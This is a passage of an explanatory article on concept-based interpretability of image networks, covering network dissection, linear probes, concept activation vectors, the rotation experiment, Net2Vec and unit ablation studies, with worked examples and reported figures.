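# Concept-based explanation of neural networks: network dissection, concept activation vectors and their influence on alignment research

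## What does it mean to read a concept inside a neural network?

Concept-based explanation describes the inside of a trained neural network in terms of properties people can name, such as "striped" or "lamp". Two of its best-known methods came out of work on image recognition in 2017. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) matched individual parts of image networks against a large stock of labelled pictures. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) looked for patterns spread over many parts and introduced a test, TCAV, of whether those patterns affected the network's answers. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, now apply closely related tools to language models.

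### Units, activations and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them and usually passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The hidden variables of a layer are its units, and the value a unit takes on a given input is its activation. A layer's activations together form a vector, which is a point in a space with one axis per unit. In an image network, a unit is one channel of a convolutional layer and produces a map of values over the image. To get a vector from such a layer, researchers either concatenate the maps or reduce each map to a single number.

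Imagine a layer with only three units, and four pictures that produce these activations:

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 1 + unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Striped shirt | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Horse | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Plain shirt | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

No single unit here separates the striped pictures from the others. Unit 1 is higher for the zebra than for the horse, but higher for the horse than for the striped shirt, so no cut-off on unit 1 classifies all four pictures correctly. Unit 2 has the same problem with the plain shirt, and unit 3 is unrelated to stripes. But the sum of units 1 and 2 is 4 for both striped pictures and 2 for the others.

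That sum is a reading along a direction. A direction is a vector *v* in the activation space, and reading an activation vector *h* along it means taking the dot product, *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + *h*₃*v*₃. This gives the last column of the table when *v* = (1, 1, 0), and the activation of unit 1 when *v* = (1, 0, 0). Reading one unit is therefore the special case where the direction lies along an axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats interpretable single units this way.

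Whether the axes deserve special attention depends on how the network is built. Elhage and colleagues give word vectors as an example where they do not. Multiplying every vector by a random invertible matrix, then undoing the multiplication in the next set of weights, produces an identical model with different axes. A non-linear function that acts on each unit separately breaks this symmetry, which gives concepts some reason to line up with units but doesn't guarantee that they will. The same non-linearity is also a reason to be a little careful with directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that scaling up a layer's activations may switch later units on or off. Going twice as far along a direction therefore need not mean twice as much of the concept.

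The table also contains a definition of "striped", of a sort. There is no formula for stripes in it, only two pictures that have them and two that do not. Concept methods work this way in general: a concept is whatever separates a set of positive examples from a set of negative ones. Kim and colleagues have the analyst gather, say, photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs, and in one of their tests 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough. The analyst can thus ask about concepts that nobody labelled when the network was trained. But the examples then carry all of the meaning. Had the positive set held only zebras and the negative set only plain shirts, unit 1 alone would have separated them, and the "striped" direction could have been a direction for animals. (Elhage and colleagues prefer the wider word "feature", partly to leave room for properties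 that a network has picked up and people do not yet understand.)

### The linear probe

One can find a direction by eye among three units, but not among the 2,048 channels in the last blocks of ResNet-50, a common image network. The standard tool for finding one there is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed for image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces similar work in language research to 2015 studies by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. He describes the computer-vision version as concurrent.

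A probing experiment starts by freezing the network. Alain and Bengio liken their probes to thermometers, and a thermometer should not heat the room, so they block any training signal from flowing back out of the probe. The next step is to run labelled inputs through the network and store the activations *h* of the layer of interest. On ResNet-50 they could push about 100 images per second through the network but read 6,000 per second back from disk, so storing pays off quickly. Then comes the probe itself, a linear classifier:

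softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *W* holds one row of weights for each label, *b* holds one offset for each label, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Fitting *W* and *b* is a convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. One then measures the probe's error on unseen inputs and repeats the procedure at other layers to see where the error falls.

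With two labels, concept and no concept, the probe draws a flat boundary through the activation space. The vector perpendicular to that boundary is a direction for the concept, which Kim and colleagues call a concept activation vector, or CAV. In the toy layer, the boundary *h*₁ + *h*₂ = 3 separates the striped pictures from the others, and (1, 1, 0) is perpendicular to it. Another method, the difference in means, takes less computation. It subtracts the average activation of the other pictures, (1, 1, 1), from that of the striped pictures, (2, 2, 1), which again gives (1, 1, 0). On real data the two methods usually give somewhat different directions.

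Alain and Bengio mostly trained their probes to predict the same labels as the network itself. For ResNet-50, with the thousand classes of the ImageNet picture collection, the probe's error was 0.99 on the raw pixels, 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the last, and it fell at every step but one. No layer can contain more information about the picture than the layer that feeds it, but the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use with depth. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file in hexadecimal code. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would help someone in the savannah. Calling a concept "present" because a linear probe can read it is therefore a stronger claim than saying that the layer contains the information in some form.

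If a probe, a classifier trained on a layer's activations, can read a concept from a network, training did not necessarily put the concept there. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across layers of random weights, before the network had been trained. A probe's accuracy therefore means little without the same measurement on the untrained network.

Alain and Bengio also saw that a probe could be trained on other labels, and they posed the general question: is there any information about factor so-and-so in this part of the model? If the factor is a concept such as "stripes", the probe becomes a concept method. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), a paper on changing a model's behaviour through its activations, still cites Alain and Bengio, as well as Belinkov.

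### Why concepts, when there were saliency maps?

At the time, the usual explanation for an image classifier's decision was a saliency map, an image that marks the pixels that most affect the prediction. The simplest kind shows the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, found that almost all surveys of explainable AI still dealt mainly with such maps.

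Kim and colleagues objected that each map covers only one picture, so a person who wants to know about cats in general has to compare many maps and draw their own conclusion. They also objected that users can't choose what the map picks out. Even if the ears light up more in one cat picture than in another, the maps don't measure how much ears matter to the class "cat". Nor do they show whether a bright patch on an ear is there because of its shape or its fur. Bau and colleagues gave a similar reason for attaching labels directly. They wrote that network visualizations in general produce images "which themselves must be interpreted".

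Some evidence suggests that people interpret saliency maps badly. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. In some of the training sets, the captions were often wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate whether each network had come to rely on the image or the caption. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps and rated how much the image and the caption had each mattered. The workers were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The experiment used only two kinds of map and two networks. The workers also never saw TCAV scores in place of the maps, so the result is evidence against saliency maps but doesn't show that people would have done better with concepts.

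Saliency maps and CAVs differ partly in what they explain. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) separates explanations of a network's processing, which address why an input led to an output, from explanations of its representation, which address what information the network contains. It puts saliency maps in the first group and studies of whole layers, single units and directions in the second, with CAVs as its example of studying directions. TCAV fits this scheme a little awkwardly because it starts from a direction and then uses it to explain the output.

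### Word arithmetic, scene networks and smiles

Directions with a meaning first drew wide attention in language research. A word vector is a list of a few hundred numbers that stands for a word. A simple network learns these vectors by predicting which words occur near each other. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found that word pairs with the same relation have roughly the same offset, or difference between their two vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), which Kim and colleagues later cited as a forerunner, gives another example, in which "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closest to "Paris".

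In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) tested how reliably this works with 19,544 such questions, counting an answer as correct only if the nearest word was exactly the expected one. In a comparison of models with 640 numbers per word, their skip-gram model got 55% of the semantic questions and 59% of the grammatical ones right, against 9% and 36% for an older recurrent network. The offsets are real, but less regular than the famous examples suggest. The search also leaves out the words in the question, so if one asks what is to "woman" as "doctor" is to "man", it cannot return "doctor". *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019) argues that a different answer should therefore not count as evidence that the model is biased.

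In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) asked whether single units in image networks are more meaningful than other directions in the space of activations. Earlier researchers had interpreted a unit by finding the images that activated it most and noting what they had in common. If φ(*x*) is the vector of activations on image *x* and *e*ᵢ is the axis of unit *i*, these are the images with the largest dot product ⟨φ(*x*), *e*ᵢ⟩. Szegedy and colleagues replaced *e*ᵢ with a random direction *v*. In both a handwritten-digit network and the 2012 image classifier AlexNet, the top images for *v* seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. They concluded that meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual units. However, they judged the images by eye, and people readily see a theme in any row of similar pictures. Bau and colleagues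 later tested the claim numerically by rotating a layer's axes, and the results counted against it.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a network that had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery, without being given object labels. For each unit, they showed crowd workers the 60 image regions with the strongest activations and asked them to name a common theme and identify the regions that did not fit it. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage, 15 detected buildings, 9 people and 6 lamps, each for a particular look or size. Another 115 did not detect objects. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the most informative one for recognizing a scene (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54). These results are much better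 evidence for meaningful units than a few chosen examples, but the method needed crowd workers for every network, and the study did not compare the units with random directions.

The last forerunner comes from image generators, networks that turn a point in a latent space into a picture. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, following Larsen and colleagues, averaged the latent vectors of smiling faces and subtracted the average for faces without a smile. Adding this "smile vector" to a face's latent vector makes the generator draw the face smiling, and subtracting it removes the smile. The same difference in means could be used to read the concept as well as write it. Its dot product with a face's latent vector detected smiles with 87% accuracy in one type of generator and 68% in another.

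Removing a smile with White's first smile vector also made the face more masculine, the same kind of problem as with the animals in the toy example. The vector came from a collection of celebrity photographs in which women smiled more often than men. Smiling women made up 31% of the pictures and unsmiling women 27%, compared with 17% and 25% for men. White repeated pictures until the groups balanced, and the side effect went away. This fix works if there is a label for whatever is correlated with the concept. A vector for removing blur also brightened the pictures, apparently because the people who labelled them had tended to call dark images blurry. The pictures had no label for brightness, so White made a new set of examples by blurring sharp images artificially.

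### Presence, use and helpfulness

Finding a concept in a network can mean at least three things, and much of the confusion in this literature comes from mixing them up. The weakest is that the concept is present, meaning that a linear probe or a single unit can distinguish inputs with the concept from inputs without it.

A concept can be readable in a layer without the model using it. In the toy example, the next layer could compute an "animal" score by subtracting unit 2 from unit 1, so that zebra and horse both score 2 and both shirts score −2. Adding the stripe direction (1, 1, 0) to any picture's activations would leave this score unchanged, because the increases in the two units cancel. Stripes are perfectly readable in this layer, but the animal score doesn't depend on them. A "zebra" score of twice unit 1 plus unit 2 would rise by 3 under the same change. Belinkov, whose review collects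 the main criticisms of probes, notes that early probing work largely assumed that a model used any concept found in its activations. Testing that assumption requires either changing the activations and observing the effect downstream, or computing how the output would respond to a small change, which is what TCAV does.

Knowing that a network relies on stripes may not help the user. Gilpin and colleagues ask for explanations in a vocabulary that means something to the user, which concepts offer almost by definition. They also pass on Herman's warning that if researchers judge explanations by how people rate them, they may end up building persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. The confident wrong answers in the saliency experiment show how easily that could happen. A better measure is whether people with the explanation do something better than people without it, such as catching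 the network's errors or predicting its next answer. Researchers can't find this out by studying activations alone.

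## How does network dissection label the units of a network?

Network dissection tests whether a concept is present in a single unit, not whether the network uses the concept. Bau and colleagues ran a dataset of labelled pictures through a trained network, compared the regions where each unit was most active with the regions that carried each label, and named the unit after the best match. The dataset replaced the crowd workers who had named units in the 2014 study of scene networks. The procedure involves no training and works on any convolutional layer.

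### From labelled pictures to a labelled unit

The dataset, Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"), combines five existing collections of pictures. The tests used 1,197 concepts from it, in six categories:

| Category | Concepts | Average number of pictures per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
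| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The counts add up to more than 1,197, probably because some words occur in more than one category. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole picture, and most other labels apply to individual pixels. A program gave each pixel one of eleven common colour names. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms and ignored words for position, so a pixel on a black cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black" at once. They dropped any concept with fewer than ten pictures.

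To score a unit *k* against a concept *c*, they proceeded as follows:

1. They ran every picture *x* through the network and stored the unit's activation map, *A*ₖ(*x*).
2. They pooled the values from all positions in all the maps and found the threshold *T*ₖ that only 0.5% of them exceed, so that *P*(*a*ₖ > *T*ₖ) = 0.005. Each unit has its own threshold, so a unit with generally high values gains no advantage.
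3. They enlarged each map to the resolution of the labels, because the map of a late layer is much coarser than the picture. Bilinear interpolation fills in the values between the original grid points.
4. They marked every pixel where the enlarged map reaches *T*ₖ. This gives a binary mask, *M*ₖ(*x*).
5. They compared the masks with *L*c(*x*), the pixels that carry the label *c*:

IoU = Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∩ *L*c(*x*)| / Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∪ *L*c(*x*)|

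The bars stand for the number of pixels in a region. Both sums run over the whole dataset before the division, so a perfect match on one picture has little effect on the result. The sums exclude pictures with no label from the concept's category, since a picture that nobody labelled for materials provides no evidence for or against "wood".

If the IoU exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept. If a unit exceeds this threshold for several concepts, it keeps the one with the highest score. To rate a whole layer, Bau and colleagues counted the different concepts that had at least one detector and called this the number of unique detectors, so ten units that detect dogs add only one to the count.

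### How good a match is 0.04?

Suppose that over the whole dataset a unit's masks cover 1,000 pixels, the lamps cover 4,000, and 250 pixels belong to both. The union is 1,000 + 4,000 − 250 = 4,750 pixels, and the IoU is 250/4,750, or about 0.053. The unit counts as a lamp detector, although three quarters of its mask area lies outside the lamps and it misses 94% of the lamp area.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), an essay sceptical that networks store concepts in single units, objects that the cutoff is surprisingly low and given without justification. It adds that even the best example units overlap with their concept by only about 30%. In ResNet, which had the most unique detectors, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, while "airplane" matched up to 37 units.

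Some of this follows from the arithmetic, because the threshold keeps the mask small. Even if all 1,000 mask pixels in the example had fallen on lamps, the IoU would be only 1,000/4,000, or 0.25. When the masks cover 0.5% of the pixels, no unit can reach 0.04 for a concept that covers more than about 12.5% of them, however selective it is. A unit is also unlikely to reach 0.04 by chance, since a mask of that size scattered at random would have an expected IoU of at most about 0.005 with any concept, an eighth of the cutoff. But that comparison is rather lenient. The label is the best match among more than a thousand concepts, and a unit that responds to the upper edge of pictures will overlap with "sky" mainly because skies tend to appear there.

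*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) splits the IoU score into its two parts for the last layer of a ResNet-18, which is more informative than the score alone. The labels from network dissection had an average IoU of 0.05. On average, only 14% of a unit's strongest activations lay on the concept that gave the unit its name, and they covered 15% of the concept's area. Many of the labels were scenes, which are hard to cover because they fill the whole picture. A "lamp detector" with an IoU of 0.05 is more active on lamps than chance would predict, but it is usually wrong to assume that it is active when and only when there is a lamp. The word "detector" suits the best units much better, such as the bus and airplane units with an IoU above 0.25 in some of the deeper networks.

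The cutoff is easier to defend for comparing networks. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors in every network but not the networks' ranking. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021), which applies network dissection to chest X-rays with diseases as the concepts, keeps the 0.04 cutoff because it uses the counts only to compare models.

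The 0.5% threshold, chosen to keep only a unit's strongest activations, also affects the labels. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied it between 0.25% and 4% in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer journal version of the paper. Tighter thresholds missed some objects, and looser ones gave more units general labels such as colours and textures. At a loose threshold, "brown" was the best label for both a unit selective for paintings and a unit selective for horses.

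A label from network dissection describes a unit at its highest activations, but the network also uses the unit's lower activations. La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a label in each, allowing combinations of concepts. The lowest range nearly always got vague labels such as "black or blue or grey", which untrained networks also produced. The middle ranges often had their own specific labels. One unit's label changed from windmills to closets to amusement parks as its activation changed. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) also found that lower activations affect the network's predictions.

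### The rotation experiment

Bau and colleagues tested Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion that a random direction is as meaningful as a single unit. They replaced the axes of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, with random ones. If the conclusion is right, the number of unique detectors should stay about the same.

This layer has 256 units, so their activations at each position in the picture form a vector *f*(*x*) of 256 numbers. Bau and colleagues drew a random rotation *Q*, a 256 × 256 matrix that turns the space without stretching it, and dissected the 256 entries of *Qf*(*x*) as if they were units. Each entry is the component of *f*(*x*) along a random direction.

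Suppose one unit responds only to lamps and another only to beds. Rotating their activations by 45 degrees replaces them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The sum is high on both lamps and beds, so its mask splits between the two and its IoU with either concept falls. The original activations can still be recovered from the sum and the difference, and the same holds for 256 units. If *g* is the part of the network that follows the layer, then a network that first undoes the rotation, *g*(*Q*ᵀ*r*), gives the same output from the rotated activations *r* as the original did from *f*(*x*).

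The rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer part of the way, using fractional powers *Q*^α with α between 0 and 1, and the number fell steadily as the rotation grew. Interpretability in their sense therefore depends on the choice of axes, and two networks with identical behaviour can differ greatly in how interpretable they are.

In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one for scenes and one for objects. The number of detectors fell in both, and fell further in the scene network, which had more to begin with. To test whether a network could learn from rotated activations, they also retrained the top layers of the scene network on them. Accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without the rotation. They also examined the best random combination for several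 concepts. For "head", its top images looked as consistent as those of a real unit, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower. That may be why Szegedy and colleagues, who looked only at top images, saw no difference between random combinations and units.

This is good evidence against the claim that all directions are equally meaningful, because the rotation changes only the axes. It is much weaker evidence that concepts are encoded in single units, because the experiment compared units only with random directions. It did not search for the best direction for "lamp", which might well match the concept better than the best lamp unit does.

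It also doesn't explain why the axes are special. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, trace this, like Elhage and colleagues, to the non-linear function after each layer, usually the one that sets negative values to zero, known as ReLU. If one shuffles the units before a ReLU, or multiplies each by a positive number, the next layer can compensate exactly. If one rotates them before the ReLU, it can't, because the function then cuts off different values. (Bau and colleagues rotated the layer's output, where compensation is possible.)

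If this explanation is right, rotation should not reduce the share of interpretable units in layers without a ReLU, and Godfrey and colleagues found that it didn't. The share fell in an ordinary ResNet-50, as in AlexNet, but stayed the same in a ResNet-50 they trained without the ReLU at the end of each block. It rose in ConvNeXt, a newer network that also has no non-linear function at that point. The modified ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt had far fewer interpretable units to begin with. So the 80% drop does not carry over to every network, or even to every layer of one network. It is therefore worth checking whether the architecture gives single units any special status before interpreting them.

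### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues compared their labels for units of an AlexNet for scenes with the phrases crowd workers had given the same units in the 2014 study. Other workers then checked these phrases, and only units with a confirmed phrase counted as interpretable. For each interpretable unit, raters saw 15 pictures with the most active regions highlighted, together with a phrase, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the regions. Human phrases and network dissection labels appeared in random order, and the raters didn't know which were which.

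| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases judged descriptive | Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Bau and colleagues call the labels at the highest layer comparable to human descriptions, which seems generous given a gap of 20 percentage points. At conv1, more than half of the labels fail. Bau and colleagues attribute this to Broden's vocabulary, because its colours and textures could describe only a minority of the units there. The percentages also leave out every unit that people could not describe, about a quarter of the units in conv5.

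Zhou and colleagues added a breakdown by type of concept, which shows where the gap at conv5 comes from. For units that detect textures, raters accepted 39% of the dissection labels and 96% of the human phrases. For objects, they accepted 75% and 90%. For scenes, they accepted slightly more of the dissection labels (86%) than of the human phrases (81%), though there were only 21 such units. Some of the disagreements are close calls, such as a unit that the method labeled "crosswalk" and people had described as "horizontal lines".

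The human check can miss that a label is too broad, whereas the IoU penalizes this. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with a set of six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that is active only on the pets. Anyone who sees only the top pictures will agree that "animal" describes them all and give the label a perfect rating, because they never see the three animals on which the unit is inactive. The IoU of "animal" is 0.5, since the unit is active on three of the six animals, while "pet" scores 1 and "dog" 0.67.

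Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for 18 measures of how well a label fits a unit. They randomly deleted half of a concept's labels, or added incorrect ones, and checked whether the measure fell as it should. IoU was one of five that passed both tests. Ratings based only on top images failed. They consider passing necessary but not sufficient, and the tests don't show where to put a cutoff. Still, the 71% at conv5 is best taken as the share of labels that fit a unit's strongest responses, and some of those labels may be too broad.

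### Architecture and training

Because the score needs no human raters, Bau and colleagues could compare many networks, mostly at the last convolutional layer. In AlexNet, colour and texture detectors dominated the first two layers, and object and part detectors became common at conv5. ResNet had the largest number of unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later placed DenseNet second. Networks trained to recognize scenes had more detectors than those trained to recognize objects, perhaps because a scene contains several objects that help to identify it.

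The training task made a large difference to which detectors a network had. Self-supervised networks learn from a task that needs no human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense, as its input had no colour. Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent whatever the task requires. A later result in the journal version fits this. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch to help write captions for pictures had many object detectors, although nobody had given it object classes.

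Bau and colleagues also tested smaller training choices by changing them one at a time from a baseline AlexNet trained on scenes. Starting from different random weights made little difference. Without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalization, which rescales the activations of each layer during training, reduced the number of detectors considerably, even though accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. They guess that the rescaling lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns, which would have the same effect as the random rotation. That can't be the full explanation, because ResNet uses batch normalization throughout and still had the most detectors of the architectures compared.

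The researchers also tested the effect of width by tripling conv5 from 256 to 768 units. Width was not the only change, because they also replaced the fully connected layers at the end of the network with a simple average over the image. The wider network had many more unique detectors at nearly the same accuracy. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

Detectors for objects and parts first appeared after about 10,000 training steps of 256 pictures each. Units did not generally shift from textures to objects during training, but individual units did change. Zhou and colleagues describe two that first detected roads and later detected cars and airplanes. When they took a network trained on objects and continued its training on scenes, just over half of the conv5 units kept their label. Most of the others changed to a label for something that looked similar.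 For example, a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls, and two other dog units became units for horses and cows.

A high number of unique detectors does not mean that a network is better, or that its average unit is clearer. The number correlated with how useful a network's activations were for new classification tasks, but the supervised and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters, which could account for much of the correlation. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the count may be biased towards large networks. ResNet's last convolutional layer has 2,048 units, while AlexNet's has 256. When they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG had the highest ratio.

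Later work with human participants gives little support to the idea that newer networks have clearer units. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested 767 units from nine networks. Participants saw pictures that activated a unit strongly and pictures that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new pictures activated it more. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and no network did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets helped. The task was easy because the two pictures came from the extremes of the unit's activation, and accuracy fell sharply with slightly less extreme pictures. These results don't contradict the 2017 ranking, which counts different concepts in one layer, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues sampled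 units from many layers and measured how well people understood each one. But they do mean that the ranking shouldn't be taken to show that deeper networks are easier to understand.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports larger differences, using automatic measures whose correlation with human judgements is above 0.74. The units of ResNets were clearer than those of vision transformers, a newer type of network that has replaced ResNets in many uses. Longer training also made units clearer. Dropout made the units of a VGG network clearer but more redundant, and had little effect on two ResNets. The most consistent improvement came from a penalty that keeps most activations near zero during training. The effects of some training choices therefore depend on the architecture, so results from a single AlexNet are weak evidence for general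 rules.

Zhou and colleagues also used the labels to explain single predictions. They trained a linear classifier on the summed activations of each unit in a ResNet's last layer. The score of a class is then a sum of terms *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, where *w*ₙ is the weight of unit *n* and *x*ₙ is its summed activation. The largest terms show which units contributed most. For a photograph classified as "gardening", the top units had the labels person, arm, plate and potted plant. In another photograph, which the classifier mistook for cutting vegetables when it showed gardening, one of the top units was a table detector that was active on the ground. The split into terms is exact for this classifier, but "plate" has no obvious connection to gardening, and a label with a modest IoU may be wrong for a particular picture. Switching labelled units off, as described in the next section, tests more directly what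 they do.

### Concepts that are not in the dataset

Bau and colleagues say the method's main limit is that a unit will score badly and look uninterpretable if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept that is hard to name. A concept can also be too specific for the labels. For example, a unit for the legs of wooden stools would overlap only slightly with "chair" and might miss the cutoff. Zhou and colleagues add that the method can miss a concept when several units represent it together or when the enlarged activation map is a few pixels out of place. A low count of detectors is therefore weak evidence that a network is uninterpretable.

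A missing concept can also lead to a wrong label, because the best match among the available concepts may still pass the cutoff. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 units of a scene network twice, with two of the collections that make up Broden. The two labels were very different for 60 of the units. One unit was labelled a pool-table detector with the first collection (IoU 0.069) and a horse detector with the second (IoU 0.171). Some units may respond to both concepts, but they found that the label from one collection usually scored below 0.04 in the other. They recommend using labelled pictures that resemble the network's training data. A larger vocabulary would also help, and later methods avoid a fixed list by writing labels in free text.

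## Do concepts sit in single units or in combinations of units?

The rotation experiment did not compare single units with the best combination of units for a given concept. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) looked for that combination in *Net2Vec*. They first reasoned that the last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 units, and a network probably needs more concepts than that to make sense of a complicated scene. If so, at least some concepts must be spread over several units.

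### The best unit against the best combination

Fong and Vedaldi kept the masks from network dissection, which mark where the activation *A*ₖ(*x*) of unit *k* exceeds its threshold *T*ₖ. Instead of picking one unit's mask, they learned a weight *w*ₖ for every unit and added up the weighted masks:

*M*(*x*; *w*) = σ(Σ *w*ₖ · 1[*A*ₖ(*x*) > *T*ₖ])

The bracket is 1 where the unit exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and a pixel counts as "lamp", say, if that value is above one half. A single unit is the special case where all the other weights are zero. They chose the best unit and fitted the weights on one set of pictures, then scored both on another, so a combination that had memorized its examples would do badly. In a second task, they used an ordinary linear probe on the units' average activations to predict whether the concept occurs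 anywhere in the picture.

At the last convolutional layer, a combination of units did at least as well as the best single unit at locating 76% of concepts and at detecting the presence of 88%. Most of the concepts that the combination detected less well had 20 or fewer positive examples, too few to fit 256 weights. Combinations improved the overlap with the concept two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels and five- to sixfold in self-supervised networks.

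Fong and Vedaldi computed the overlap scores only on pictures that contain the concept, so false detections in other pictures don't lower the scores. A "lamp" mask could cover half of every picture without a lamp and still get the same score. The presence task includes pictures without the concept, and it shows an even clearer advantage for combinations.

The combinations don't need to be large. When Fong and Vedaldi kept only the units with the largest weights and refitted them, the overlap peaked at 8 units for parts and materials and 16 for objects, but 128 for colours. Units that matched a concept well on their own also tended to get large weights. So network dissection seems to pick out relevant units, but each is usually only one part of the best available detector. Units also contribute to several concepts. For example, one unit in AlexNet was active on the torsos of sheep, horses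 and cows.

The weight vectors allow a weak form of word arithmetic. The vector for "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" is closest to the vector for "sky", but their cosine similarity is only 0.17, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction.

### Removing units from a classifier

Net2Vec measures how well units match a concept, but not whether the network relies on them. Researchers usually test reliance by ablation, which means setting a unit's activation to zero, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and seeing what gets worse.

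Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to ask whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on zebras and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit active on zebras alone scores 1.

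A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from early layers and was absent in later ones. In a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, selective units were no more important than the rest. Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the five that generalized best withstood the loss of units better than the five that generalized worst. They concluded that research based on highly selective units may be misleading.

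There are two reasons not to take this as a refutation of network dissection. One is that the damage is an average over all classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit for beds from an AlexNet that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy went from 50.6% to 50.4%, which looks like nothing. But accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points on one class in 365 moves the average by only 0.06 points, so an average can hardly register this sort of damage. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units cost some class over 10 points. (The worst of 365 changes will always look fairly bad, so I would put more weight on the pattern of affected classes than on that last figure.)

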